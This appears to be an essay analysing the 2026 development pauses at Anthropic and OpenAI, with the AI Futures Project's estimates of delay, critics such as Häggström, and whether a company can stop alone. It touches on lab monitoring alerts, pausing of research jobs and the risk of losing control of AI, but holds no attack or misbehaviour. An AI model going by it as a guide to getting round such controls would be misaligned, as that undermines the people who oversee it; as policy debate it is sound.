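It is hard to decide which research counts as safety work. OpenAI, for example, lists better reward models, which grade a model's behaviour during training, among its alignment techniques. A better grader could make a model both more honest and better at its job. Anthropic currently decides for itself what counts. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this, but does not mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of which jobs used the new model. Such a log would be an easy improvement, since a company can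 record which model its research jobs use.

### How much time the steps buy

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated how waiting periods affect two milestones, the full automation of AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
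| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The figures are medians, and the group stresses that the range of possible results is wide. The figures also depend on generous assumptions. For the 14-day estimate, the group assumed that the rule would stay in force throughout the period when AI is rapidly taking over research. For the longer wait, it assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. A company that applied the rule only to major new models would lose less time.

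The same group estimates from its modelling that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because research continued. Staff could keep improving their training methods and existing models, so a run that starts in January can begin with better methods than one that started in November. The estimate does not measure whether the delay served Anthropic's stated aim, which was to improve its security and alignment first.

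### Practice for a larger pause, or too small to matter?

Lifland calls the 14-day delay "non-negligible" and thinks it is a good way to practise pacing. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards the law he wants, and hopes to formalise them over time. He opposes a general halt, so he is practising for a limit on the speed of development, but some of the experience would be useful in a halt too. OpenAI has learned to shut down research jobs and restart them selectively. When its monitors raise their most serious alert, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Anthropic has learned what it takes to move more than 100 technical employees from one kind of work to another.

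So far, the companies have practised only the parts of a pause that they control. Neither has paused because a rival did, or let an outsider decide when it could resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

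Olle Häggström thinks small delays are not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if Anthropic were six generations of models away from losing control of its AI, the 14-day rule would gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to about 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and he wants development to stop rather than slow down.

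Häggström's figure of 84 days is deliberately generous to Anthropic, because work continues during the wait. The AI Futures estimates run to weeks rather than months, though they are for different milestones. So he is right that the steps are very small if the aim is simply to postpone a catastrophe. He also gives Amodei little credit for proposing a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, since Anthropic will not wait that long unless its rivals must. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

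That principle supports stopping alone only if doing so would cause a delay. A company that stops alone delays the frontier by little more than its lead. With a three-month lead, the delay would be several times what AI Futures estimates for the 14-day rule, but hardly more than the 84 days that Häggström dismisses. Much of the case for stopping alone therefore has to rest on its effect on other people. The position Häggström supports includes that effect in its name, Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this position, and Buterin and Mowshowitz have defended it against him.

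A shocking announcement by a leading company might persuade a government to make every company stop, which a 14-day wait is unlikely to do. But Karnofsky expected people to dismiss one company's stop as a false alarm unless the evidence of danger was convincing. Nobody has tried it, so the disagreement is mostly about how politicians would react.

Häggström's criticism is strongest if making AI safe will take many years, as Lifland also believes. In that case, short pauses are worthwhile as practice only if they lead to a much longer one. If the main danger is poor security that companies can fix in weeks, short pauses are useful in themselves. OpenAI's experience is a reason not to rely on them too heavily, since it needed a second pause within a month of restarting its largest run.

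### Can a company stop alone?

Infobae observed in September that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let outsiders watch it, while any real slowdown depended on others. That was no longer true by the end of November. Both companies had shown that they could stop important work on their own for days or weeks, without an agreement, an antitrust waiver or a law, as Sacks had said they could.

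A more careful version of the claim is that a company loses too much by stopping alone. The companies do report real losses. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value during those months, so the delay did not scare investors away. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that several of the company's cautious choices led to large losses, but thinks that other considerations sometimes left it no choice. If so, such a delay shows that Anthropic could withstand the losses, but not that it would choose to accept them.

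A company that falls behind may also lose less influence than its leaders fear. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. He concedes that this works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists among a critic's complaints the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's account is right, that remark is too strong, and Anthropic could pause for somewhat longer than it implies and still influence other companies.

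The 2026 pauses do not show that one company can slow frontier AI development as a whole. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August announcement with Meta's acceleration, and Google released several frontier models in the autumn. The pauses also do not show whether a company could survive a long stop. The September halt lasted 11 days, and Anthropic continued its other research while it postponed pretraining. Stopping all frontier research for six months would be much harder for a company to survive, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered to do it alone.
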